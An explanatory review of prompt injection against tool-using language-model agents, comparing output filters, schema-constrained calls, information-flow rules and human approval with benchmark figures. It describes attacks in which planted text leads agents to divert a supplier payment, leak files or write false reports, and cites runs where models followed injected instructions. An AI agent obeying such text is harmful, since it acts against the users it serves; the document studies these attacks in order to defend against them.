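# Capability versus safety in tool-using language model agents: output filtering, schema-constrained calls and human approval compared

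## How a tool-using agent works and how the text it reads can steer it

A language model takes in text and produces more text. A tool-using agent is a language model connected to software that acts on what the model writes. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as for an email search or a bank payment. A program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. Such agents already do a wide range of office and technical work. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assembles ten open-source examples, including a coding assistant, an email sorter, a trading agent and a banking assistant that pays bills.

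To do such work, an agent has to read text written by strangers, who can use that text to try to steer it. Developers commonly respond by filtering the model's inputs and outputs, constraining the form of its requests, or asking a person to approve its actions. All of these restrict the agent, so comparing them means measuring how well it still does its job (benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks it completes when nobody is attacking), how often attacks succeed (the attack success rate), and what the defence costs to run.

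### The agent loop

An accounts assistant at a small company will serve as the example throughout. It can read email, read files, pay suppliers, send email and write reports. Someone in the finance office asks it to pay the latest invoice from a supplier, Harlow Paper, and to write a short report on that invoice for the records. From there the work goes round a loop:

1. The developer's software sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions (the system prompt) and a description of each tool.
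2. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The first call might ask for recent emails from Harlow Paper.
3. The software executes the call.
4. The software adds the result, here the text of the emails, to everything the model has received so far.
5. The model processes the whole of that text and writes its next call: open the attached invoice, then make the payment, then save the report.
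6. When the model writes an ordinary reply in place of a tool call, the loop ends and the user sees the reply.

The pattern has an academic precursor in ReAct, a method by Yao and colleagues that alternates reasoning with tool calls. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) credits it with better answers to questions that take several steps. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes much the same loop for its Claude models and states, "The model never runs anything on its own." This matters for security because a developer can add a check between the model's request and the action.

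In the style that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* prescribes, the payment would look something like this in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs each field's name with a value.

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_07",
  "name": "pay_supplier",
  "input": {
    "payee": "Harlow Paper Ltd",
    "account_number": "00417725",
    "amount": 4180.00,
    "currency": "GBP",
    "reference": "Invoice 2041"
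  }
}
```

The `id` lets the software match a result to the call that produced it, `name` specifies the tool, and `input` holds the arguments. The developer writes a schema in advance that declares which arguments each tool takes. These declarations also reach the model as text. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, they go into the system message.

The only value the user typed was the supplier's name. The model copied the account number, the amount and the reference from an email or its attachment. Looking these up was most of the job, so an assistant that could not do it would be of little use. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls jobs like this context-dependent tasks, meaning that the agent has permission to act on what it finds. It reviews 78 papers on attacks and defences and concludes that many of the defences, and the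 benchmarks that test them, largely overlook such tasks. A defence that kept the agent from using anything in its inbox would block the attack, but it would also block the payment the user asked for.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text written by an attacker that a model treats as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the conversation. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in data that the agent reads while working for somebody else. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model complies.

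An indirect attacker needs only a way to put text where an agent will read it. *LivePI* (2026) lists emails, group chats, local files, web pages, code repositories and the responses of other software as possible places. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the problem as a mismatch of authority, because the author of a web page is entitled to decide what the page contains but not what a reader's agent does next. In the accounts example, the attacker controls one email in the inbox but cannot log in to the assistant or call any of its tools.

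A clerk who opened that email would see that it came from an outsider and treat it accordingly, but a model receives it as part of a single string. In the format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models, this string contains the whole conversation, including the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's question, and the model's earlier calls and their results. Special markers show where each message starts and stops and whether its role is system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The roles are ranked, with tool results at the bottom, and the model should follow the higher-ranked message when two conflict. But the markers are part of the same string, and whether the model respects the ranking depends on its training.

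Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which keep the typed text separate from the command so that the database can never execute it. David C argues that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that operation separates instructions from data. On this view, prompt injection may never have a fix as complete as SQL's.

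In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much several models rely on role markers to tell who wrote a text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for each of the five roles, including the model's private reasoning, and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which markers surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then marked text that sounded like a user as a tool result. In three of the models, style outweighed the label, and the classifier rated the text as user text with an average probability of 79 to 88%. The same measure also predicted behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where role confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest.

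Not every instruction planted in an email will work. In a separate test on OpenAI models from 2025, Ye and colleagues hid a plain fake command in a web page. The smaller gpt-oss model followed it in 26% of trials, and every other model followed it in 2% or fewer. A more elaborate attack raised the rate to between 56% and 70%. Ye and colleagues explain that current models resist attacks they recognise from training but don't reliably track who is speaking.

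*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025), a commentary on a research paper of the same name, recommends designing agents on the assumption that once an attacker's text has entered the input, the attacker controls everything the model produces afterwards, including tool calls. Given the 2% figure, this assumption is too strong as a description of how models usually behave, but it is the safer basis for a design because the designer does not know which attack will come.

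### The confused deputy

Long before language models existed, security researchers called a program in the assistant's position a "confused deputy". Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells "a nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the operating system let it write to any file in that directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

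The code that saved the debugging output had been correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy argues that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the system that housed it, and could not specify which one a given write relied on. Hardy favours fixing this with a capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Users can then give the compiler only the permissions they already have.

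The accounts assistant is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It has the finance office's authority to move money, and it can be steered by the words of an email whose sender has no such authority. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) draws the same parallel. David C thinks the agent's case is worse than Hardy's, because an ordinary confused deputy can be fixed, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable" and the developer can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does.

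### Four cases

The same email from the attacker can lead to quite different results. Suppose the user asks the agent each time to pay Harlow Paper's invoice and report on it.

1. A call unrelated to the task. The assistant emails the company's payroll file to an outside address. Nothing about paying or describing an invoice involves payroll.
2. A malformed call. The assistant calls the payment tool but leaves out the account number, or gives the amount as a phrase where the tool expects a number.
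3. A well-formed payment to the attacker's account. The call has the same fields as the JSON above, each with a value of the right type, but the account number is the attacker's.
4. A false statement in a permitted report. The assistant pays the right amount to the right account, then writes in its report that Harlow Paper has changed banks. It has not, and whoever pays the next invoice may rely on the report.

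The malformed call (case 2) often happens without an attacker. Anthropic treats it as routine. The software returns an error that names the missing field, and Claude retries two or three times before apologising to the user. A retry fixes the form of the call, but the model still has to find the missing account number. If it takes the number from the attacker's email, case 2 becomes case 3.

Zhou and colleagues recorded an attack very close to the diverted payment of case 3. In their banking setup, third parties can submit invoices with a note attached. An automated testing service wrote a note intended to divert a payment from the real vendor to an account holder called Alice. In one run the assistant fetched the invoice, selected Alice as the payee, filled in a payment method, and then asked the user for confirmation. The run ended there, before any money had moved, so Zhou and colleagues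 did not count the attack as a success. In a similar task in *AutoDojo* (2026), the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file, and the attacker has written part of that bill.

The test environment that Aljumaily and colleagues built around industrial work includes a counterpart to the false report (case 4). In one of its 13 tasks, the agent writes a status report on pressure, and the attacker tries to get a false statement into it. The agent has full permission to write that report.

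Cases 3 and 4 are both semantic manipulation, an attack in which the agent's action meets every formal rule but departs from what the user meant. A wrong account number has its own field, which a program can compare with a list, while a wrong sentence is part of free text. Willison illustrates the difference with an agent asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The agent fixes its plan and the recipient's address before it reads anything, so a poisoned calendar entry cannot change where the email goes, but it can still corrupt the email's contents.

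### Where the defences sit on the loop

```
request -> model -> proposed call -> SCHEMA -> ARGUMENT POLICY
        -> ACTION FILTER -> APPROVAL GATE -> execution
        -> result -> RESULT FILTER -> back to the model
```

A result filter inspects or rewrites what the tool returned, such as the text of the attacker's email, before the model reads it. A schema forces the call into a declared structure of fields, types and permitted values as the model writes it. Software must enforce that structure during generation, because OpenAI warns that describing it in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow it. An argument policy is a fixed rule in ordinary code that checks the values in the finished call. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that money may go only to a verified contact. An action filter, usually another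 model, judges the proposed call or message before it takes effect. An approval gate stops execution until a person accepts or rejects the proposed action.

The checks can run in a different order from the one in the diagram, and developers often merge neighbouring checks. The gate in *LivePI* marks each proposed call as allow, review or block, so a single component handles both automatic refusal and referral for review. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes a retail bank's payment agent that extracts five fields from the customer's request: the recipient's name, the bank, an account or other identifying number, the amount and the purpose. The bank's "schema validator" then checks the form of those fields and applies some banking rules, such as rejecting an amount of zero, so it also serves partly as an argument policy. Finally, the customer confirms the payment.

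Confirmation steps that look the same to the user can depend on different parts of the system. In the run with Alice's invoice, the assistant paused because of an instruction in its system prompt, so the pause depended on the model following that instruction. With a true approval gate, the software that executes the call holds the payment until a person approves it, whatever the model writes.

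## What capability, safety and cost mean here, and how each is measured

Most figures on how well agents work and how often attacks succeed come from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks and attacks that researchers run in a simulated environment. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the most popular benchmark for prompt injection, and later studies have largely kept its definitions.

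### How AgentDojo scores a test

AgentDojo simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an online bank. Each environment has invented data, tools for reading and changing that data, ordinary user tasks and attacker goals. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 security test cases.

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
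|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one banking test, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file, while the attacker's goal is to have as much money as possible sent to another account. The test runs like this:

1. The benchmark software loads the bank's data and inserts the attacker's text somewhere a stranger could plausibly have written it.
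2. The agent goes round its loop until it gives the user a final reply.
3. A utility function written for that user task examines the reply and the bank's records before and after the run. It returns yes or no for whether the agent did the job.
4. A security function written for that attacker goal returns yes or no for whether the agent carried it out.

Both functions are ordinary code. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. The choice of judge also changes the measured attack success rate. In *INFUSE* (2026), a model judged 19.6% of attacks successful, while a rule-based check counted 15.4%.

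These yes-or-no answers produce three rates. AgentDojo measures benign utility over the 97 user tasks and the attack success rate over the 629 test cases. It also measures utility under attack, the share of those test cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. If the accounts assistant paid both Harlow Paper and the attacker, the case would count as a successful attack and a utility failure. If the attacker's text confused the assistant so that it paid nobody, the attack would have failed, but utility under attack would still fall.

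AgentDojo scores from different years may come from different sets of test cases. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote extra attacker goals involving mass data theft. These have since become part of AgentDojo, according to *agentdojo inspect*, the US government's catalogue entry for the CAISI version. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) counts 949 cases, 320 more than the earlier 629. Eight more goals across the 40 Workspace tasks would produce that increase.

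Capability also includes autonomy, meaning how much the agent gets done without a person's help. None of these rates measures autonomy. An assistant that asks a clerk to confirm every payment could have perfect benign utility and still save the clerk little time.

### One attempt and many

AgentDojo normally gives each attack a single try, but someone who can send the accounts assistant one email can usually send fifteen. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

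```
1 - (1 - p)^k
```

The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 2% and *k* is 15, all fifteen attempts fail with probability 0.98^15, or about 74%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 26% of the time.

Attempts are often not independent, and an average can hide this. Suppose the 2% comes from fifty tasks, and the attack always succeeds on one of them and never on the other 49. Fifteen attempts per task would still succeed on only that one task, so the rate would stay at 2%. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports a similar pattern for five attacker goals, each tried 25 times. Repeated attempts raised average success from 57% to 80%, whereas independent attempts with a 57% chance each would have raised it to almost 100%.

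The formula works better in some settings. Aljumaily and colleagues found that attempts on a small open model were close to independent when the attacker varied the prompt. Cumulative success after ten attempts was 99.6%, compared with 93.6% when the attacker kept sending the same prompt.

An attacker who learns from each failure can also do much better than the formula predicts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes a test of seven web-browsing agents in which the attacker could revise an injection up to 64 times. The original injection succeeded on 0.49% of tasks against GPT-5.5, which would imply about 27% after 64 independent attempts, but the measured rate was 65%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the formula overestimated the rate, giving about 73% when the test measured 31%. The formula is a useful warning about small percentages, but researchers need to run the attempts to measure a *k*-attempt rate.

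Attack success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report on a public hacking competition, divides successful attacks by the number of chats that participants opened. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) scores only the model's next turn after the injection, and requires the right tool with almost exactly the right arguments. The two papers' rates are therefore not directly comparable.

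### Weighting attacks by harm

CAISI's five goals ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. A plain average gives all five equal weight. CAISI recommends looking at each goal separately, since a low success rate on a very damaging attack may matter more than a high rate on a trivial one.

One way to combine them is to multiply each goal's success rate by a severity score and add the results to get the expected harm. Suppose a harmless email scores 1 and a diverted supplier payment scores 100. The email attack succeeds 40% of the time against one version of the accounts assistant and the payment attack 2%, an average of 21%. Both attacks succeed 10% of the time against another version. The second version has about half the average attack success rate but about four times the expected harm (10.1 against 2.4). The severity scores are a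 judgement, and a different office might choose others.

### What a defence costs to run

Some costs are easy to measure. A defence that sends text to a second model adds delay and extra model calls, which researchers count in tokens, money or turns of the loop. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, measured both for CaMeL, a system that fixes the agent's plan before it reads any outside data. On AgentDojo, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent. Its attack runs in the banking and Slack environments took 8,417 seconds, compared with 3,348 for a simpler result filter.

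A false block occurs when a defence stops something harmless. Benign utility falls if the task fails as a result, and a clerk who has to investigate the alarm loses time. Even a low false-block rate can waste a lot of time when attacks are rare. If one email in 10,000 is malicious, a filter that wrongly stops 1% of harmless emails raises about 100 false alarms for every real attack.

Approvals per task measure how often the agent interrupts somebody. The labour of writing policies is harder to measure, because a rule that works in a benchmark may need rewriting for each office. Xiang and colleagues discuss a CaMeL rule that permits a transfer only if the recipient comes from the user. An agent asked to pay an emailed bill under this rule could not use the payee's details in the bill. Somebody has to notice the problem, write an exception, and work out what else the exception allows.

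### Trade-offs as a frontier

Suppose the finance office tests three defences for its assistant, with these invented results:

| Defence | Benign utility | Attack success rate | Approvals per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 6% | 90 |
| B | 70% | 9% | 0 |
| C | 60% | 1% | 0 |

A beats B outright if we consider only utility and attack success, because it completes more tasks and lets through fewer attacks. Neither A nor C beats the other outright. The defences that no other defence beats outright form the Pareto frontier, and moving along it means trading some utility for safety.

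Whether C's extra safety is worth having depends on how often attacks come and how much they cost. If an attacker targets one task in 100, then over 2,000 tasks the office faces 20 attacks, and C prevents one success that A would have allowed. It also leaves 320 more tasks undone. On these figures, C is the better choice only if one successful attack does more damage than 320 unfinished tasks. (This treats utility as the same with and without an attack, which is a simplification.)

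With the approvals column included, B is no longer strictly worse than A, because A needs human approval for most tasks and B never does. A defence can therefore look strictly worse than another just because the comparison leaves out a cost.

Both patterns occur in real results. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, tested several defences on AgentDojo with the model gpt-oss-120b. Their own result filter had 48% benign utility and 0.5% attack success under the strongest attack, better on both measures than a trained injection detector (39% and 4.1%). A tool filter, which has the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside data, had higher utility than the result filter (65%) but also higher attack success (5.7%).

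Debenedetti and colleagues found, however, that several defences raised benign utility, presumably because they put more emphasis on the user's instructions. Small gaps in utility may also be noise. With 97 tasks, a benign utility of 70% has a sampling margin of roughly nine points either way, so the six-point gap between A and B could easily be due to chance.

### Counting autonomy

Autonomy matters most for defences that apply fixed rules, because blocking a harmless action shows up only as a loss if the score records just completed tasks. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier evaluations were unfair because they allowed defended agents no human approvals but implicitly allowed undefended agents an unlimited number.

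These defences use information-flow control, a form of taint tracking. Software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. A consequential call, such as a payment, may run automatically only if the agent's context contained no untrusted text when it chose the call. Another rule lets the agent send data only if every recipient has permission to read it. A call that satisfies none of the rules that apply to it goes to a person.

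Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures based on the number of calls in each run that would need approval. HITL (human-in-the-loop) load is the total of these counts over all successfully completed tasks. TCR@*k* is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* approvals. TCR@0 measures completion with full autonomy, and TCR@∞ is ordinary benign utility with a person always available.

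Four agents were compared on AgentDojo. Basic asks for approval of every consequential call. Basic-IFC asks only when a call breaks a rule. FIDES also hides untrusted data behind variable names, so the planning model can pass an email's contents to a tool without reading them. A separate model without tool access can extract details from the hidden text. Prudentia, the new design, adds knowledge of the rules to FIDES and must justify opening a hidden variable. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data once. If a trusted colleague has emailed a list of ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals.

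With GPT-5 as the model, the results were:

| Agent | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | TCR@∞ | HITL load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic-IFC | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

With no approvals for either agent, FIDES scores 22 points higher than Basic. Under the older comparison, it appears 15 points worse, at 57.1% against 72.3%. Prudentia completes about as many tasks with no approvals as Basic does with unlimited approvals. Over 97 tasks, Prudentia averages about 0.1 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.7 for Basic.

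The argument depends on what the office would otherwise do. The fixed rules save a good deal of work if the office would have required approval for every payment. If it would instead have let an undefended agent run unsupervised, it would have got the 72.3% with no interruptions, so by using the rules it gives up some convenience for protection.

The gains also vary by model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 61.4% of tasks with unlimited approvals, against 72.2% for Basic, and its load was 23.8, against 7.8 for FIDES. The average GPT-4o banking task also cost more with Prudentia than with Basic-IFC (3.9 cents against 0.4) and took more turns (6.2 against 2.9). Kolluri and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce either.

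They counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that a person would approve the harmless calls and catch the malicious ones. The attack success rate of zero that they report for AgentDojo therefore depends partly on a perfect reviewer, an assumption they did not test. The Harlow Paper payment would probably still need such a reviewer, because the account number comes from an untrusted invoice, even if the planning model never reads that invoice.

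Prudentia also blocked every attack on *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark, without needing any approvals. *WASP* uses working copies of GitLab and Reddit, where an attacker can write posts but cannot alter the rest of the site. The user tasks are simple, such as commenting on a post or upvoting it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can post the requested comment without reading the text that contains the injection. Its stricter version of the benchmark makes the comment depend on what that text says. Prudentia's perfect score on the original tasks is good evidence that hiding unneeded text works, but it provides little evidence about jobs like paying an invoice.

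### How scores can mislead

A weak model can look safe because it cannot carry out an attack. Evtimov and colleagues scored separately whether an agent started following the attacker's instructions and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Agents started between 16% and 86% of the time but finished only 0% to 17% of the time. The conference abstract of *WASP* calls this "security by incompetence", and it is unreliable protection because the next model may be able to finish the attack. Other failures can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), some page formats reduced the number of successful attacks only because the page exceeded the amount of text the model could process.

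AgentDojo allows a partial check of whether an agent resisted an injection or was simply unable to carry it out. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that researchers can give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user task. If the agent can't do it even then, a failed injection is weak evidence of resistance.

Testing with a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, because its developers can tune it to those attacks. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks against an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using some of AgentDojo's Workspace tasks for development and others for the test. The attack success rate rose from 11% with the strongest existing attack to 81% with the strongest new one. Debenedetti and colleagues anticipated this problem and designed AgentDojo so that others could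 add attacks, but the problem remains in any study that runs only the supplied attacks.

Flaws in benchmarks can distort measurements of both utility and safety. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found AgentDojo cases in which the attacker's text overwrote information the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill, so no agent could have completed the task. Some utility functions also failed an agent for sending one extra message along with the right one. After the researchers fixed these problems, an undefended GPT-4o agent's utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. In another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the software forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection and then counted any use of them as a successful attack. Letting the agent choose its own tools reduced the attack success rate from 73.6% to 9.3%.

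The choice of tasks can favour particular defences even when the code is correct. The tool filter does well on AgentDojo partly because many user tasks only require reading data, while the attacks require changing something. The filter cannot help in the 17% of cases where the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attack. Xiang and colleagues add that only six of the 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or policy mid-task, so a defence that forbids such changes loses little measured capability.

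Yu and colleagues tried to correct for agents that appear safe because they do very little. Their measure, "Risk", is the attack success rate divided by utility under attack, so a Risk of 3% means three successful attacks for every 100 tasks completed under attack. Risk penalises a defence for lowering utility, but only if some attacks still succeed. If none succeed, Risk is zero whether the agent completes 90% of its tasks or 1%. With the model qwen3-32b, one version of their filter scored 0.00 while benign utility fell from 83.5% to 37.1%.

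Yu and colleagues' headline Risk for undefended gpt-oss-120b is 13.8%, but that average includes a zero for the condition with no attack. The ratio is 47% under the strongest attack alone, which is the more relevant figure if the attacker can choose the attack. The ratio also doesn't account for severity, repeated attempts or approvals, and it covers only the attacks in the benchmark. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark leaves out attacks like the diverted Harlow Paper payment, where only a value in the call is wrong.

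## Does better instruction-following make a model easier to hijack?

The developer of the accounts assistant will occasionally replace its model with a newer one that makes fewer mistakes and needs less explanation. There is an argument that this upgrade will also make the assistant easier to hijack. If so, capability and safety conflict inside the model itself, before anyone adds a filter, a schema or an approval gate.

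### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. An agent is useful because it acts on instructions in ordinary language, and some of these are in documents. Harlow Paper's invoice, for example, states which account to pay and which reference to quote.
2. The user's instructions and text written by strangers reach the model through the same channel, as one string of tokens.
3. A model that is better at following instructions follows them better wherever they come from.

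If all three are true, a model that is better at following the user's instructions is also better at following an attacker's.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Silent Egress*, a study of an agent that automatically fetches a preview of any web page the user mentions. They call the problem in premise 2 "context flattening" and list four ways in which a more capable model could be more vulnerable to hijacking. If it uses tools more reliably, it is more likely to make the call an attacker asks for. If it follows instructions better, it complies more with injected ones. A longer context window leaves more room for an attack, and better reasoning makes a multi-step attack easier to carry out. They write that a perfect instruction-follower "would carry out injected instructions exactly as written".

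Lan and colleagues argued for this trade-off but didn't test it. They ran only one model, the small open qwen2.5:7b, and suggested that because of the trade-off, their results might understate the risk from larger models. Their data offers some indirect support for the point about reasoning. When the attack needed a single outbound request, it reached the attacker in about 99% of runs. When the model had to split the job across several coordinated requests, at least one reached the attacker in only 77% of runs. A stronger model would presumably have done better at splitting the job.

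### Ability, obedience and knowing who is speaking

The argument conflates three properties of a model: the ability to carry out the attacker's task, obedience (readiness to follow instructions in a piece of text), and the ability to tell who gave an instruction. Ordinary tests of instruction-following measure the first two. They don't measure the third, because every instruction in them comes from someone entitled to give it.

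Ability and obedience combine to produce the attack success rate:

```
attack success = P(obeys) x P(completes the task, given that it obeys)
```

Suppose the assistant's old model obeys the attacker's email 40% of the time but completes only 25% of the tasks it starts. The attack then succeeds 10% of the time. The new model obeys only 15% of the time but completes 90% of the tasks it starts, so the attack succeeds 13.5% of the time. Someone who saw only the success rates would wrongly conclude that the more capable model was more likely to obey the attacker.

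*INFUSE* shows signs of this effect. The benchmark tests 19 models with a command line in an isolated environment, using 40 long computing tasks and 56 possible attacks. A model acting as judge marks a run as compromised if the injected text influenced what the agent did, and separate code checks for concrete results, such as altered credentials. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the judge marked 16.8% of runs as compromised, but the code found the attacker's result in only 7.5%. For GPT-5, the figures were 26.3% and 25.8%. This is consistent with GPT-3.5-Turbo often starting the attacker's task and failing, and GPT-5 rarely failing. But the two scores don't cleanly measure obedience and completion, since for GPT-5.4 the code found more successful attacks (19.6%) than the judge found compromised runs (12.6%).

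Premise 3 depends on the remaining property, the ability to identify who is speaking. A model could become better at following the user's instructions because it has become better at inferring what the user wants. That would make it harder to hijack, since a user who wants an invoice paid does not want the payroll file sent to a stranger. Ye and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often where role confusion was high, which suggests that identifying the speaker matters a great deal.

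### Training a model to rank instructions

The main reply to premise 3 is that developers can train a model to treat instructions differently depending on their source. Instruction-hierarchy training starts from a ranking of sources like the one in OpenAI's gpt-oss format. The developer then creates examples in which a lower-ranked message conflicts with a higher-ranked one. For instance, a user might ask an office assistant to summarise an email that contains an order to forward a file. Training rewards the summary and penalises forwarding the file. In other examples, the lower-ranked instructions are compatible with the higher-ranked ones, such as a user's request for a reply in French, so that the model does not learn to ignore everyone except the developer. If the training worked perfectly, following instructions well would include prioritising the right source, and premise 3 would be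 false.

The cleanest evidence that such training helps is a comparison in *INFUSE* of two Meta-SecAlign models with the Llama models they were built from. Meta-SecAlign adds training against prompt injection, in effect a two-level hierarchy of the user's instruction over everything else. Across 400 pairings of tasks and attacks, it reduced attack success from 25.8% to 11.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Because the models in each comparison share a starting model, differences in general capability are unlikely to explain the drop. The larger model was slightly easier to hijack than the smaller one before the extra training and slightly harder afterwards, but both gaps could be noise.

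Those attacks were fixed in advance. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports a competition in which people wrote new ones. The Claude and GPT models resisted these attacks notably better than models from the other families, including the 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model.

Developers can also state the ranking in the prompt. Lan and colleagues told their agent to treat web content as data and never as commands, which reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 67% over 30 runs. Tagging the web text as untrusted made no difference on its own, and both measures together left the rate at 57%. A similar instruction in *INFUSE*, repeated every time the agent read something, was more effective. It reduced the average rate for five models from 58.2% to 14.3% on tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable on them. The largest drop, 68.6 points, was for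 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had been the easiest of all 19 models to hijack. This complicates the original argument, because a model that readily follows instructions may also follow an instruction to ignore those in the files it reads.

Ignoring instructions in tool results causes problems when the agent should do what a document tells it. Harlow Paper's invoice may ask the payer to quote a reference and send confirmation to a particular address. The user expects the assistant to do both, and an assistant that ignored every instruction in a tool result would do neither. A coding agent has the same problem with the installation steps in a project's README file. In *INFUSE*, the repeated instruction reduced task completion by 16.9 points for Gemma-3-12B but raised it by 8.6 points for GPT-4o-mini and 42.4 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These runs all contained attacks, so the gains probably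 came from agents that no longer got sidetracked. The results don't show how often a model would ignore a harmless instruction that its user wanted it to follow.

A ranking of sources cannot settle such cases by itself. The invoice's request to quote a reference and the attacker's request to use a new bank account both arrive in tool results, so they have the same rank. The model has to judge which of them the user's request covers. GPT-5 seems to have misjudged this in *INFUSE*. It often treated injected instructions as preliminary steps in the user's task, carried them out, and then did the task. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. A ranking also doesn't help when the attacker gives no instruction and only supplies a false account number.

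### Early evidence, 2023 and 2024

The idea that larger models might be easier to hijack predates most tool-using agents. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest, described in *Inverse Scaling*, to find tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. One of the 11 winning entries was a prompt injection task with 1,000 examples. Each prompt told the model to ignore any instructions in the input that followed, and that input contained an instruction. Performance improved with scale at first and then declined, a pattern McKenzie and colleagues call inverted-U scaling.

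The declining half of that curve fits the argument, but it is weak evidence about agents. Most of the models in the contest had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. The task also measured the probability a model assigned to the right continuation, so nobody observed a model choosing between two instructions and acting on one. McKenzie and colleagues concluded more cautiously from such reversals that a trend among smaller models may not continue in larger ones.

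Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, came closer to testing the argument directly. They gave eight models a question and a passage of search results, with a second question planted at the end of the passage. The system prompt told the models to ignore instructions in the search results. The planted question was harmless and the passage contained its answer, so answering it took no special skill. This design largely removes ability from the comparison and leaves obedience and the recognition of sources. Li and colleagues scored the outcome as an instruction discrimination rate:

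```
rate = A_user / (A_user + A_planted)
```

`A_user` is the model's accuracy on the user's question, and `A_planted` is its accuracy on the planted one. A model that answers only the user's question scores 1, and one that answers only the planted question scores 0.

Li and colleagues also measured instruction-following for seven of the models using AlpacaEval, which tests how well models carry out general requests from users. Claude-2, LLaMA2-70B-Chat and Zephyr-7B all scored between 90% and 93%, but their robustness differed widely. Claude-2 was one of the two most robust models in the study, Zephyr was the least robust, and LLaMA2-70B did no better than some much smaller models. Li and colleagues concluded that instruction-following ability and size "may not necessarily correlate" with robustness. They warn in the abstract, however, that models with a better grasp of context could be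 more susceptible, because some forms of injection swayed even the robust ones. With eight models from several developers, the study could rule out a strong correlation between instruction-following and robustness, but not a weak one.

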